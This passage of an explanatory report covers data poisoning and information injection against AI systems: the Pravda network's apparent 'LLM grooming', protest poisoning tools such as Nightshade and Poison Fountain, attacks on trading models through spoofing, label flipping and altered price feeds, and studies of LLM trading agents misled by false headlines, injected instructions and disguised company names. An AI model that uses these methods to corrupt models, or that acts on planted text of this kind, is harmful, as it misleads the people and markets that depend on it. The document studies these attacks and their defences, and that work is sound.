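Developers could keep poisoned comments out of training data by removing all comments from pages, or by filtering them separately from the articles. They would lose useful discussion, and people could still publish poisoned text on their own websites.

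### The Pravda network

The best-known campaign of that kind involves the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network has about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites only republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, and about 40 have names that refer to regions of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

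Few people seem to read these sites. The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the sites were meant for machines to read. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the group's researchers call the practice "LLM (large language model) grooming". They describe the intent as potential, and nobody appears to have produced a document or witness to confirm it.

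A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. The figure was widely cited and soon criticised.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or its rules for scoring answers. They also object that it used obscure prompts meant to get past safety filters, and that it counted some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran their own audit, putting 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in four separate sessions from Manchester and four from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, with only four doing both.

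Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard, five matched very specific stories on Pravda sites, and three concerned well-known falsehoods that large news outlets had already debunked. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of the citations, and the prompts about specific Pravda stories produced the other 20. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject finds the Pravda article because there is little else to find. A writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) later tried two of NewsGuard's claims on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots called them false, though he describes his test as anecdotal.

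Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations across all types of prompt. Their results are good evidence that the network had not corrupted chatbots' answers in general, but weaker evidence about its owners' intentions. A propagandist who understood search engines would target data voids, topics with so little coverage that one article can supply the whole answer. The researchers acknowledge that somebody can create a data void on purpose. Lawfare treats accidental exposure to laundered stories and deliberate grooming as separate problems, but a single article in a data void could be an example of either.

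The two audits also can't be compared directly because they used different prompts and scoring rules. Thirteen prompts are too few to estimate how often ordinary users see false claims. Alyukov and colleagues call their audit preliminary.

### Search results or training data

Commentators often describe the Pravda case as data poisoning. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, for instance, writes that the network's articles enter the training data of major chatbots. But NewsGuard, as quoted by Meduza (2025), said the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", the pages a chatbot looks up while answering. That would be information injection rather than data poisoning.

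A link to a Pravda article is evidence that the chatbot retrieved the page, but it doesn't show whether the model was trained on it. In the April audit, nearly all these links came from Copilot, but Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Seventeen of the 21 cited no Pravda site. Those 17 may have come from training data, other websites or the model's tendency to agree with the question, and the audit could not distinguish between these causes.

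A better test would be to ask a model the same questions with its search tool switched off, and to compare versions trained before and after the false story appeared. Researchers could also search open datasets for the articles. Curation would probably remove many of them. Filters that remove duplicates should catch stories copied word for word across sites, though not translations, and a developer can block 150 known domains with a short list.

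The same list would remove the sites from a chatbot's search results within hours, but it would not change a model already trained on their articles. That model may not have learned the false claims, though, because most claims about a war compete with many other reports. A claim in a data void has no such competition, like the trigger in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

### Poisoning as protest

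Artists and programmers have also begun to poison data to damage models trained on other people's work without permission. The best-known tool for artists is Nightshade, which a research group released in January 2024. It alters a picture in ways that people barely notice but that lead an image generator to associate the picture's subject with something else. Artists run it on their own work before posting. The caption stays true, so this is a form of clean-label poisoning.

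*Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that people downloaded the tool Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. It cites a result in which fewer than 100 altered pictures corrupted the image generator Stable Diffusion XL's output for one prompt. It also notes that later studies found such protections weaken when developers adapt their training or enlarge the pictures first. Nightshade therefore works in the laboratory against a developer who takes no precautions, but there is no public evidence that it has damaged a commercial generator.

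Poison Fountain is an anonymous project that became known in January 2026. It aims to feed web crawlers enough bad data to sabotage the language models trained on it. According to Futurism, a source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Website owners who join set their servers to recognise AI crawlers and pass their requests to Poison Fountain, which generates a new piece of false text or faulty code each time. Human visitors still see the normal site.

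Supporters of such tools see them as resistance. An essay in Stuff (2026) places data poisoning in the tradition of civil disobedience and workplace sabotage, alongside hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls. Thomson, a lecturer in digital media, defends artists who poison data as responding to an intrusion on their moral rights. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) accepts that people can often manipulate models but finds it hard to count such methods as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. In the anti-AI forums that *Anti-AI in the Wild* examined, 46% of the discussions announcing a new tool also contained scepticism about it.

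The argument for Nightshade seems stronger than the one for Poison Fountain. An artist who alters her own pictures affects only people who train on them, and mainly what their models learn about the subjects shown. Poison Fountain produces errors on any subject for any crawler its users choose to redirect. A public archive such as Common Crawl passes those errors on to universities and small companies as well as to the firms the protesters are targeting.

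### How far the protest poison has travelled

*Anti-AI in the Wild* collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and checked 322 of them by hand. It found at least one defect in 68% of those, such as a misused programming function or a baseball report about a team that doesn't exist. It found no error in the rest, so some of the supposed poison may be harmless.

Common Crawl had saved very little from Poison Fountain. In the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, the researchers found 14 of its documents, ten of them code. They found more from tarpits, programs that waste crawlers' time by trapping them in an endless maze of computer-generated pages. A tarpit called Nepenthes accounted for 495 documents. The researchers also searched more than 443 million documents in the training corpus FineWeb and found one Nepenthes page, which came from an earlier crawl.

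These counts come from sites run by the tools' developers. They leave out whatever AI companies collected with their own crawlers. That amount could be much larger, but the companies don't publish it.

Filters would not reliably stop the rest. When the researchers ran Poison Fountain's output through four public curation procedures, the results depended on its format:

- StarCoder2, a procedure for code, kept 93.6% of the code samples, against 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The share with defects was about the same after filtering as before.
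- C4 kept 50.8% of the text samples, FineWeb 13.0% and DCLM 0.1%. Most of the losses came from a rule that rejects documents in which too many words contain no letters, which removes genuine technical manuals at an even higher rate.

The result for code assumes that somebody has uploaded the code to a public repository, because StarCoder2 draws on repositories rather than web crawls. Another tool, Slopinator, already automates such uploads.

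The researchers trained no model on any of this material, so its effect is unknown. The 250-document result is a poor guide because Souly and colleagues' documents all taught one response to one trigger, while Poison Fountain's contain thousands of unrelated mistakes, most of which ordinary text contradicts. Together, these mistakes should cause something more like a general loss of quality.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied that kind of loss. They trained matched pairs of models, one on clean text and one with some of the text corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

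relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × (share of poison)^a

A simple argument predicts that a is 2. Training on clean data brings the model close to the lowest error it can reach. A little poison moves it away from that point by a distance proportional to the poison's share. Near that point, error rises with the square of the distance, as height does near the bottom of a bowl, so the added error should rise with the square of the poison's share. In the experiments, a was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. Halder and colleagues think this is because models learn a good deal from rare examples, which the argument does not account for.

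The exponent a determines how quickly the damage falls as the poison is diluted. If the share of poison falls by a factor of 100, the damage falls by a factor of 10,000 when a is 2, 100 when a is 1 and 10 when a is 0.5. In every case the damage shrinks as the clean data grow, which Souly and colleagues found does not happen with backdoors. Fourteen documents in Common Crawl should therefore have no measurable effect on a large model, and Poison Fountain would have to supply a noticeable fraction of the training data to achieve its aim.

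Small models trained on narrow collections are more exposed, because the same number of bad documents makes up a larger share. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* raises a similar objection to the movement, that big AI companies filter their data while the specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on smaller datasets with fewer checks. It is unknown whether data poisoned in protest has reached any such system, but a hospital's supplier would be less able than OpenAI or Google to find it and pay for retraining.

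## Market data used by trading models

Trading models learn mainly from prices, which come from traders trying to profit at each other's expense. A trader can make money within seconds if another trader's model misjudges the market, whereas a careless crowdworker gains almost nothing from a wrong label. False market data is also more expensive to produce than a web comment, because a fake order may execute, and only a few companies control the feeds that carry prices.

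### From trades to predictions

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical automated trading system. Software first turns raw market data into a few summary figures. A prediction model, or alpha model, then estimates whether a price will rise or fall, and a set of rules determines whether to buy, sell or hold. More than 80% of alpha models use technical indicators, which are computed from past prices and trading volumes. Others use company accounts or economic reports, and some use news, which exposes them to false headlines.

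Some models also learn from the order book, an exchange's list of offers to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted. If traders are offering to buy many more shares than others are offering to sell, the price is more likely to rise in the next few moments.

Software usually labels market data. It cuts the price history into overlapping windows of, say, 30 days and labels a window "buy" if the price rose afterwards. An outsider therefore can't submit false labels directly, as a Gmail user can. But a false price can have the same effect, because it may change the label of an earlier window as well as the contents of later ones.

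Developers retrain trading models often because patterns fade as conditions change and other traders exploit them. If a developer retrains a model every week on the latest 250 trading days, one day of false data makes up 0.4% of the training set and stays there for about 50 rounds of training.

An attacker can also add a little poison before each round of updates to a model. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes a 2024 experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which the model's error rate was only 0.73% after ten rounds but reached 30% after fifteen. The data were artificial points in two dimensions, so the experiment doesn't show how fast a trading model would fail. It does show that little damage after several updates doesn't mean the next few will be safe.

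### Orders placed to be cancelled

Any trader can add to the order book by placing an order. In spoofing, which many countries ban, a trader places orders intending to cancel them, so that others misread supply or demand.

Suppose a model measures the balance of an order book like this:

imbalance = (shares in buy orders − shares in sell orders) ÷ (shares in buy orders + shares in sell orders)

With orders for 1,000 shares on each side, the imbalance is 0. A spoofer who wants to sell his shares at a higher price places orders to buy 3,000 shares, slightly below the current price so that they are unlikely to execute at once. The imbalance rises to (4,000 − 1,000) ÷ 5,000, or 0.6. The model predicts a rise and buys, which pushes the price up. The spoofer sells at the higher price and cancels his buy orders.

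Spoofing puts misleading data into the order book that all traders share, although each entry is accurate in a narrow sense. The spoofer did place the orders, and other traders could have accepted them until he cancelled, but the orders falsely suggest that he wanted them filled. An exchange that checked its order book for missing or altered entries would find nothing wrong, just as Wikimedia's check of its revision records can't detect a false edit.

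The spoofer in this example attacks a model that is already trained, so this is information injection. If a developer later trains a model on the same records, the training may even hurt the spoofer. The records contain large buy orders that were cancelled, after which the price probably fell back, so the model could learn to give such orders less weight.

Spoofing is also riskier than posting a comment. The spoofer may end up with 3,000 shares he didn't want if another trader accepts his orders before he cancels them, and regulators monitor trading for manipulation. In 2020 Goldblum and colleagues used a machine-learning attack to work out which orders would make a trading program change its behaviour. Nehemya and colleagues point out that the attack works only for rarely traded shares, because a busy order book can change completely before the attacker's orders reach it.

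### Label flipping on one share

An attacker who can edit stored training data can poison a trading model without moving the market. *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2022) tested label flipping on a convolutional neural network, a type of model that detects short patterns in its input. The network was trained on Google's daily share prices from 2006 to 2014 and tested on prices from then to 2018. Its input was 30 days of price changes, and its output was "buy" or "sell", based on its prediction of the price 14 days later.

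The researchers trained a clean model and simulated the profit it would make on each training window. They then flipped the labels of the least profitable 10% of windows and trained a new model on the altered data. If the clean model had bought just before a large fall, for example, the correct label was "sell", and flipping it to "buy" taught the new model that the losing trade was right.

| Measure | Clean model | Poisoned model | Change |
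|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.65 | 5.8 | +119% |
| Simulated profit | $2,748 | −$915 | −133% |

"Loss" in the table measures prediction error, not money, and is high when a model gives the correct label a low probability. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, fell only slightly, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might have missed the attack. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell so little because it counts every mistake equally, while the attack targeted the most expensive ones.

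In their survey, Zeng and colleagues report the result as an increase in "losses" of more than 130%. This figure matches the fall in simulated profit, from a gain of $2,748 to a loss of $915. It does not measure money lost by a real trader or the rise in the model's prediction error (its "loss" in the technical sense), which was 119%. They also say the data included futures returns, but the original experiment used only Google's share price.

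Even the correct figures are weak evidence. If the loss is an average over predictions, as is usual, a model that always gave both labels a 50% chance would score about 0.69. The clean model's 2.65 is far worse, so it was often confident and wrong even without poisoning. Chance also had a large effect. Gallagher and colleagues trained another clean model with the same design but different random starting values for a separate test, and its loss was 4.95, close to the poisoned model's 5.8. They report only one clean and one poisoned model for label flipping, so some of the difference may not be due to the flipped labels. Repeating the training many times would have shown how much.

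The attacker in this experiment needs access to the model and its training data. Gallagher and colleagues have in mind malicious employees and hackers, not ordinary contributors. An outsider would have to falsify prices to flip the same labels. The training period has roughly 2,000 windows, so flipping 10% of the labels means flipping about 200. If each label depends on two closing prices, one at the end of the window and one 14 days later, a single false price can flip at most two labels. The outsider would then have to falsify Google's closing price on at least 100 days, and anyone could compare those prices with other records.

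Label flipping may be a greater danger elsewhere in finance. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Kure and colleagues swapped labels between random pairs of fraudulent and honest insurance claims. With 5% of the labels changed, the share of fraudulent claims that the model caught fell from 88% to 47%. Random errors usually do much less damage, but if one claim in ten is fraudulent, changing 5% of all labels through these swaps mislabels a quarter of the frauds. Insurance staff also decide many of these labels, so there may be no public record to check them against.

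### Small changes to a broker's feed

Most traders get prices through a broker or a data vendor, because exchanges deal directly only with their members. Whoever controls the feed can change the prices a customer's model receives without changing the real price. Nehemya and colleagues studied three such attackers: a dishonest broker, a hacker inside an honest broker's systems, and a hacker who intercepts the data on its way to one customer.

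Their attack leaves the training alone and aims at a finished model. It adds a small fixed pattern of changes, v, to the prices and volumes in each window, x. The attacker looks for a pattern that satisfies

model's prediction for (x + v) = "rise"

for as many windows as possible, while keeping the changes below a chosen size. He can't calculate a new pattern for each window, because the market will have moved before he finishes. So he finds one in advance that works on many past windows and hopes that it will also work on new ones.

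Nehemya and colleagues tested this on three neural networks that used 25 minutes of share prices to predict the direction of the next five minutes. The networks were right about two-thirds of the time on unaltered data. The researchers built each pattern of price changes from 120 windows, taken from three trading days in January 2018, and tested it on data from the following six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or roughly 27 cents on a share worth $1,100.

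With the pattern added, the networks predicted a rise in more than 92% of windows on average, although the price rose in only half of them. Random changes of the same size altered that rate by no more than 2%. The pattern became less effective over the weeks and was least effective during a sharp market fall in February 2018, when it had to make the networks predict a rise from data full of falling prices.

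An attacker may not need to know which network the victim uses. For IBM and Apple shares, patterns built for one network made the other two predict a rise in 93% to 95% of windows. But all three networks had learned from the same data, prepared with the same code. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a risk to traders who copy the same open-source program than to a firm that keeps its own design secret.

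These tests used separate windows of prices rather than a continuous feed. A program that makes a prediction every minute rereads 24 of the previous 25 minutes each time, so the planted pattern moves one place out of position. The attacker could rewrite the earlier prices to realign it, but a program that had stored the original prices would detect the change. Nehemya and colleagues measured predictions instead of trades. They suggest that several misled programs could set off a chain reaction across the market, but didn't simulate one.

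Producing the same pattern by buying and selling shares would be much harder, because other people's trades would keep disturbing it. Gallagher and colleagues note the same problem for their own attacks on a finished model. In one attack, they changed every price in a window by up to $4.55, about the share's average daily movement, and the loss rose from 4.95 to 18.72. In another, they changed only one price out of 30, by up to $10.42, and did about half as much damage to the simulated profit. Somebody attempting either attack in the real market would also have to pay for every price movement.

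A hacker who controls a feed can make money in other ways, such as trading from customers' accounts, but tiny price changes are hard to notice. Market data already contain errors from software faults and delays, and a trader may mistake a 0.02% difference for one of them.

### Checks on a price feed

Nehemya and colleagues tried to detect their own attack with two detectors trained on the exact pattern the attacker would use, which gave the defender an unrealistic advantage. One detector still failed to find the altered data. The other, a neural network, found more of it but raised many false alarms. Both got worse as the weeks passed.

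They also retrained the trading models on altered windows with the correct labels. When these windows made up 40% of the retraining data, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to around 70%, but the models' accuracy on normal data also fell, from almost 70% to just under 60%. That lost accuracy may cost a trader more than the attack would, because random guessing between two possible answers is already right half the time.

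Comparing prices from several brokers works better in principle. An attacker who controls one feed can't easily change the others, and the trader can discard prices that don't match. But each extra feed costs money, and honest brokers' prices can differ briefly because their data arrive at different times. Fast traders may prefer to accept the risk. A regulator can compare many brokers' records afterwards, though by then the trades will have gone through.

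These experiments from 2021 and 2022 used small networks, so they are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed against a large firm's current system. Who can change the feed matters just as much for a newer model.

### The temperature sensor in Paris

A person with no access to a broker's systems could still corrupt a feed at the point where the data is measured. The best recent example involves a betting contract that relied on a single weather sensor. No machine-learning model is known to have been misled.

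Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events, offered contracts on the highest temperature in Paris each day. It settled them with readings from an automatic station that Météo-France, the French weather service, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of 6 April 2026, the station's temperature reading suddenly rose by 4°C. On 15 April, the reading reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9°C, then jumped to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*.

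One trader bet $119 that the temperature on 15 April would go above about 18°C and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). That is a return of about 180 to 1, so other traders must have considered the outcome very unlikely. Another user had won $14,000 on the first spike, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026).

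The evidence for tampering is fairly strong. An analysis cited by NPR found that no other station in the area had recorded the jump, and that the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. Humidity at the station dropped abruptly at about the same time, as it would if somebody warmed the air around the instrument. Météo-France told DL News that its complaint to the airport police rested partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". The two contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than double the usual volume, though some of that money may have arrived after people noticed the spikes. Members of online forums suggested that someone used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody has confirmed the method.

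The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to OFAC, France's anti-cybercrime office. ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator, states only that the sensors "may have been hacked". AFP's *France blocks access to betting site Polymarket* reported the hacking as a fact in July, when ANJ ordered internet providers to block the site for promoting illegal gambling. Polymarket says it is talking to the prosecutor's unit. Neither the AFP report nor CommentCaMarche's *C'est terminé pour Polymarket* (2026), also from July, mentioned an arrest.

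Polymarket switched to a station at Paris–Le Bourget airport on 19 April. This removed the suspect sensor, but the contracts still depended on one device, so anyone who could reach the new one could try the same thing. If a contract used the median of three stations, an attacker would have to tamper with at least two. Polymarket could also ignore a sudden rise that no nearby station recorded.

Other people depend on the same readings. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the airport's weather data for take-offs and landings, and some insurance policies pay out automatically when a measurement crosses a set level. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies such policies, told The Straits Times that he noticed the false data quickly because he watches the station closely. A developer who only downloaded the station's records to train a forecasting model could have mistaken both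 spikes for real weather.

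## News and posts read by trading agents

On 23 April 2013 a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes the companies in the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in market value, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes*. The fall was brief, and the figure measures the drop in share prices, not permanent losses to investors.

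It is unclear how much of the selling came from automated traders, since people were reading the tweet too. *Fake News, Real Crashes* treats the episode as a warning about automated trading, but its researchers know of no published estimate of how many programs were reading the tweet. The hackers had to break into a trusted account, which an ordinary contributor can't do. Recent studies examine whether a trading program built on a language model would act on a false story from a much less trusted source.

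### Agents that trade on news

The agent tested in *Fake News, Real Crashes* is typical of the simpler designs. Its input contains a stock's recent prices and technical indicators, the agent's current holdings and a news section. It outputs a decision to buy, sell or hold, a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. Putting a false story in the news section is information injection, which doesn't require the attacker to submit ratings for training or control the price feed.

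Small investors can now use such agents with real money. In 2026 the broker Robinhood began a trial that lets customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts. *Fake News, Real Crashes* reports that Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed, and that US lawmakers have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission how it will supervise this kind of trading.

For *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026), Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov surveyed 27 people who work in finance, mostly at asset managers and hedge funds. Nineteen said it was at least somewhat common in their industry to use AI to judge the mood of news or to trade on it. Twenty-four thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could mislead such a system into a wrong trade. The researchers contacted people they had found online, and about a third replied, so the answers may not represent the industry.

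*A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) finds that most systems that turn news into a trading signal don't control for the quality of the source. An earlier paper, *Fake News, Real Crashes*, reviewed 15 academic trading systems and found none that both verified a story's origin and compared it with other outlets.

### An attacker who can only post

The attacker in *Fake News, Real Crashes* can only post on a site such as X or Reddit. He doesn't know the agent's model or instructions and can't take over a news agency's account. The researchers wrote 62 short false items and used 47 of them in their two main sets of tests. The study covered about 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 US stocks, and the researchers posted nothing online.

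The researchers first recorded the agent's decision on each stock without a false item, then added one and counted the attack as a success if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. When they repeated the decisions 150 times with no false item, none changed, so random variation in the model's replies can't explain the results. In about 95% of the successful attacks in the main test, the agent changed its action, for example from holding to selling.

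The main test compared 25 of the false items with 20 injected instructions, such as orders to ignore the trading strategy, and ran each one ten times on every stock.

| Text added to the agent's input | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One false fact about the company | 79% |
| False technical indicators | 65% |
| The same claim from several supposed sources | 62% |
| A few selected pieces of evidence | 53% |
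| A vague claim about the market's mood | 51% |
| All false information | 62% |
| All injected instructions | 14% |

A quarter of the injected instructions told the agent to misuse tools it didn't have. The rest succeeded 16% of the time, still far below the rate for false information.

An instruction to abandon the trading strategy conflicts with the developer's task, so the agent has a reason to disregard it. The agent has no such reason to disregard a report that the company's chief executive has been arrested, because the developer has told it to use news as evidence, and selling would be sensible if the report were true.

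Two false news items, one about an arrest and one about a finance director's resignation, changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks in every repetition. They still worked when the researchers surrounded them with up to 240 other headlines, but those headlines were invented remarks about the wider market and none contradicted the false story. The agent took account of which company a story was about, and changed its decision only 7% of the time when the false news named a different one.

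### Credibility cues and planned trades

The researchers also changed the wording of five false items to see what made them convincing. Removing either the named source or the signs of urgency from the arrest story cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. They conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility more than to the claim itself. Hedging the stories, for instance by calling them unconfirmed, reduced success by 60% to 80%.

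The fall to 0% comes from one story about one stock, with five repetitions of each version. The test also doesn't fully separate style from content. The details the researchers removed as source cues included references to investigators and a halt in trading. Both are facts about the event, and they would make an arrest more believable to a careful human trader too. *Fake News, Real Crashes* cites another study in which the claimed publisher made no difference to language models' forecasts of events.

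False technical indicators changed the agent's decision 91% of the time when it was about to hold, but only 12% of the time when it was about to buy. The researchers explain that false indicators can easily create a reason to trade where the agent had none, but can't overturn a purchase that the real indicators already support.

The definition of success probably explains part of this difference. The false indicators suggested that the price would rise, so an agent already planning to buy could believe them and still place the same order, which would be counted as a failed attack. The agent would have held ten of the stocks and bought the other five, so other differences between the companies may also have contributed. False facts worked in both situations and changed every planned purchase.

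These rates apply only when the false item has already reached the agent. The researchers inserted the item themselves and did not measure how often a news service or search tool would pick up a post from an unknown account. A real attacker would succeed less often against an agent that reads only established news agencies.

### Larger models

The main agent was a 130-line program built on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly old model. The researchers argue that small investors would choose a cheap, fast model because news loses its value within minutes. They also tried five of the strongest items on two more capable models, using five stocks and three repetitions.

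| Model | False facts | Vague mood | False indicators | Several supposed sources | All five items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o ignored the false indicators, which it could compare with the real ones in its input. It had nothing to compare the false story about an arrest with. GPT-5 ignored that story on the two stocks where it had planned no trade, but on each of the other three the story changed its decision at least a third of the time. GPT-5's poor result on false indicators is hard to interpret because every column except the first and last is based on a single item and five stocks, so one stock accounts for 20 percentage points.

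In most of the tests, a label marked the added text as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the text had this label, but it did in 46% of trials when the same text appeared as an ordinary headline. Under those more realistic conditions, four models from three companies changed their decisions in 46% to 72% of trials. The researchers had picked the 12 items that worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so randomly selected items would probably have changed fewer decisions.

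Stronger models released since the study may be more sceptical, but even they can't confirm an arrest by reasoning about a headline. They would have to search for other reports or wait for them, and the tested agent could do neither. The study is a preprint that covers only US stocks and English text, and it reports most of its averages without margins of error.

### Teams of agents

Some trading systems divide the work among several copies of a language model. *Fake News, Real Crashes* tested three arrangements on eight stocks, each ending with the same trading agent:

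- In a hierarchy, three analysts sent their assessments to a fourth agent, which combined them for the trader. False items changed the decision 9% of the time, compared with 75% for a single agent.
- In a chain, a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, which reported to the trader. The success rate was 28%.
- In a debate, three analysts exchanged views over two rounds before the trader decided. The success rate was 74%, so the debate gave almost no protection.

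The false story appeared in at least one analyst's output in every run, even in the hierarchy. In the hierarchy, the trader received a cautious summary that included the story among several considerations, and usually didn't act on it. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to each other until they seemed to agree. All three had read the same feed, so their agreement was no better evidence than one analyst's opinion, much like matching answers from crowdworkers who copy from the same chatbot.

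The 9% result needs a further test before anyone relies on it, because the researchers compared the hierarchy's decisions with and without false news but did not give it true news of similar importance. A system that ignores a false report of an arrest might also ignore a true one, in which case it would be safer but less useful. Without false news, the hierarchy and the single agent each traded only one of the eight stocks, which is too few to show whether the hierarchy still reacts to real events.

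Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, studied similar systems with data on four technology stocks and Bitcoin from the first three months of 2026. They replaced a tenth of the articles that the news analyst read with false ones, and counted an attack as successful only when the system switched to the trade the attacker wanted. The table gives their results for GPT-4.1 in four arrangements of three analysts covering prices, social media and news.

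| Arrangement | False news meant to cause a sale | False news meant to cause a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts vote | 0.7% | 44.2% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading each other's | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Analysts work in sequence | 5.2% | 41.6% |
| One agent combines the reports | 5.6% | 23.6% |

Voting gave the best protection against false sales and the worst against false purchases. One corrupted analyst can't outvote two honest ones who agree. But on 44.6% of the days when an attack could cause a purchase, at least one honest analyst already voted to buy, so one false vote could create a majority. When the attacker corrupted two of the three analysts, the success rate rose to 68.7%.

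The best arrangement also depended on the model. With Qwen3-235B, a large open model, letting the analysts revise their reports raised the success rate to 29% for sales and 85% for purchases, both the highest of the four arrangements. Na and colleagues think the revision round spread the false report instead of diluting it. The 85% comes from only 48 days, because Qwen already planned to buy on most of the others.

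Na and colleagues conclude that no arrangement of agents is inherently robust. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026), which added negative posts to the social-media feeds of similar systems, emphasises that some arrangements dampen the effect. These conclusions are compatible, because *Contagion on the Trading Floor* also describes the systems as "not inherently robust", and all four arrangements that Na and colleagues tested resisted false purchases better than a single agent did. With GPT-4.1, the attacks' average success rates were 29% to 48% against the teams and 70% against the single agent, though these averages include an attack that requires access to an agent's instructions.

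The studies' results differ more clearly on which arrangement is best. Passing the analysts' reports to one agent worked best in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, but in the table above it allowed more false sales than any other GPT-4.1 arrangement. The hierarchy in *Fake News, Real Crashes* had an extra step between the analysts and the trader, and the studies used different models, false items and definitions of success. A developer would therefore have to test the whole system, including the model, before trusting its arrangement.

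### The cost of a false story

False news that changes an agent's trades doesn't always lose it money, because the result also depends on how prices move. In a two-month simulation on six stocks, *Fake News, Real Crashes* fed constant false news to an agent with $10,000 and the option to borrow another $10,000. Each positive item made the agent commit about $16,000, and it ended with $1,309 more on average than it would have had without the attack, mainly because one of the stocks rose sharply. Negative items cost it $309 on average.

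Na and colleagues also found that, in most cases, changing one decision had no effect on the final value of a $100,000 portfolio. A continuous attack could do more harm. The voting system beat a strategy of holding the same assets by 12.3 percentage points without false news, but by only 0.3 points with false articles urging purchases. These figures exclude trading costs.

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, tested how false news affected trading agents, using a month of past trading in about 100 US stocks. An agent that chose its own tools and actions earned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% with false news. A second agent, which followed fixed steps, earned 5.8% with false news and had much smaller swings in value.

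Yan and colleagues suggest that the fixed steps partly protected the second agent, but their results don't establish this because they include no figures for that agent without false news. The second agent also invested only 27% of its money on average, compared with 69% for the first, so any bad decision would have cost it less. One month is too short to separate the effect of the news from luck. Most of *TradeTrap*'s other attacks require access inside the system, for example to falsify the agent's record of its own holdings.

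### Disguised headlines

Rizvani and colleagues reported the largest loss, but their attacker must be able to alter a headline. The attacker might be a dishonest editor, a hacker or a company writing about itself. One version of the attack replaces letters in a company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so that the model no longer recognises the company. The other adds negative words to the page's code, which the model reads but a browser doesn't display.

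Researchers attacked a simulated trading system that combined a price forecast with the mood of headlines about ten large US companies. Without an attack, the system started with $1 million and gained 19.2% over 14 months. The researchers then altered the headlines about one company on one day and ran the whole period again, repeating this for every company and every day with news about it.

Disguising the name reduced the final return by 3.7 percentage points on average, or about $37,000. The hidden words reduced it by 3.2 points. The often-quoted figure of 17.7 points is the worst result among thousands of simulations. It covers the full 14 months, although the paper's summary calls it an annual return.

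That result came from altering Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024, in the first month of the simulation. Both versions of the attack produced exactly the same loss on that day, which suggests that the loss came from the missed trade and its effect on later trades, not from the details of either method. Disguising Nvidia's name one day later would have increased the final return by 4.6 points. An attacker can't know in advance which days will be expensive for the victim, so the averages are a better guide to the risk.

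FinBERT, a small model trained on financial text, matched fewer than 1% of the disguised headlines to the right company, while OpenAI's o3 matched 88%. With o3, the attack changed the final return by only half a point on average.

A developer can also restore the headline's original letters before the model reads it. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a program that does this, and it stopped their first attack every time. An attacker could switch to characters that the program doesn't cover, but these would still be unusual, so a better filter might find them. The false reports in *Fake News, Real Crashes* are ordinary sentences, so they contain nothing for such a program to correct.

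### Many agents reading one feed

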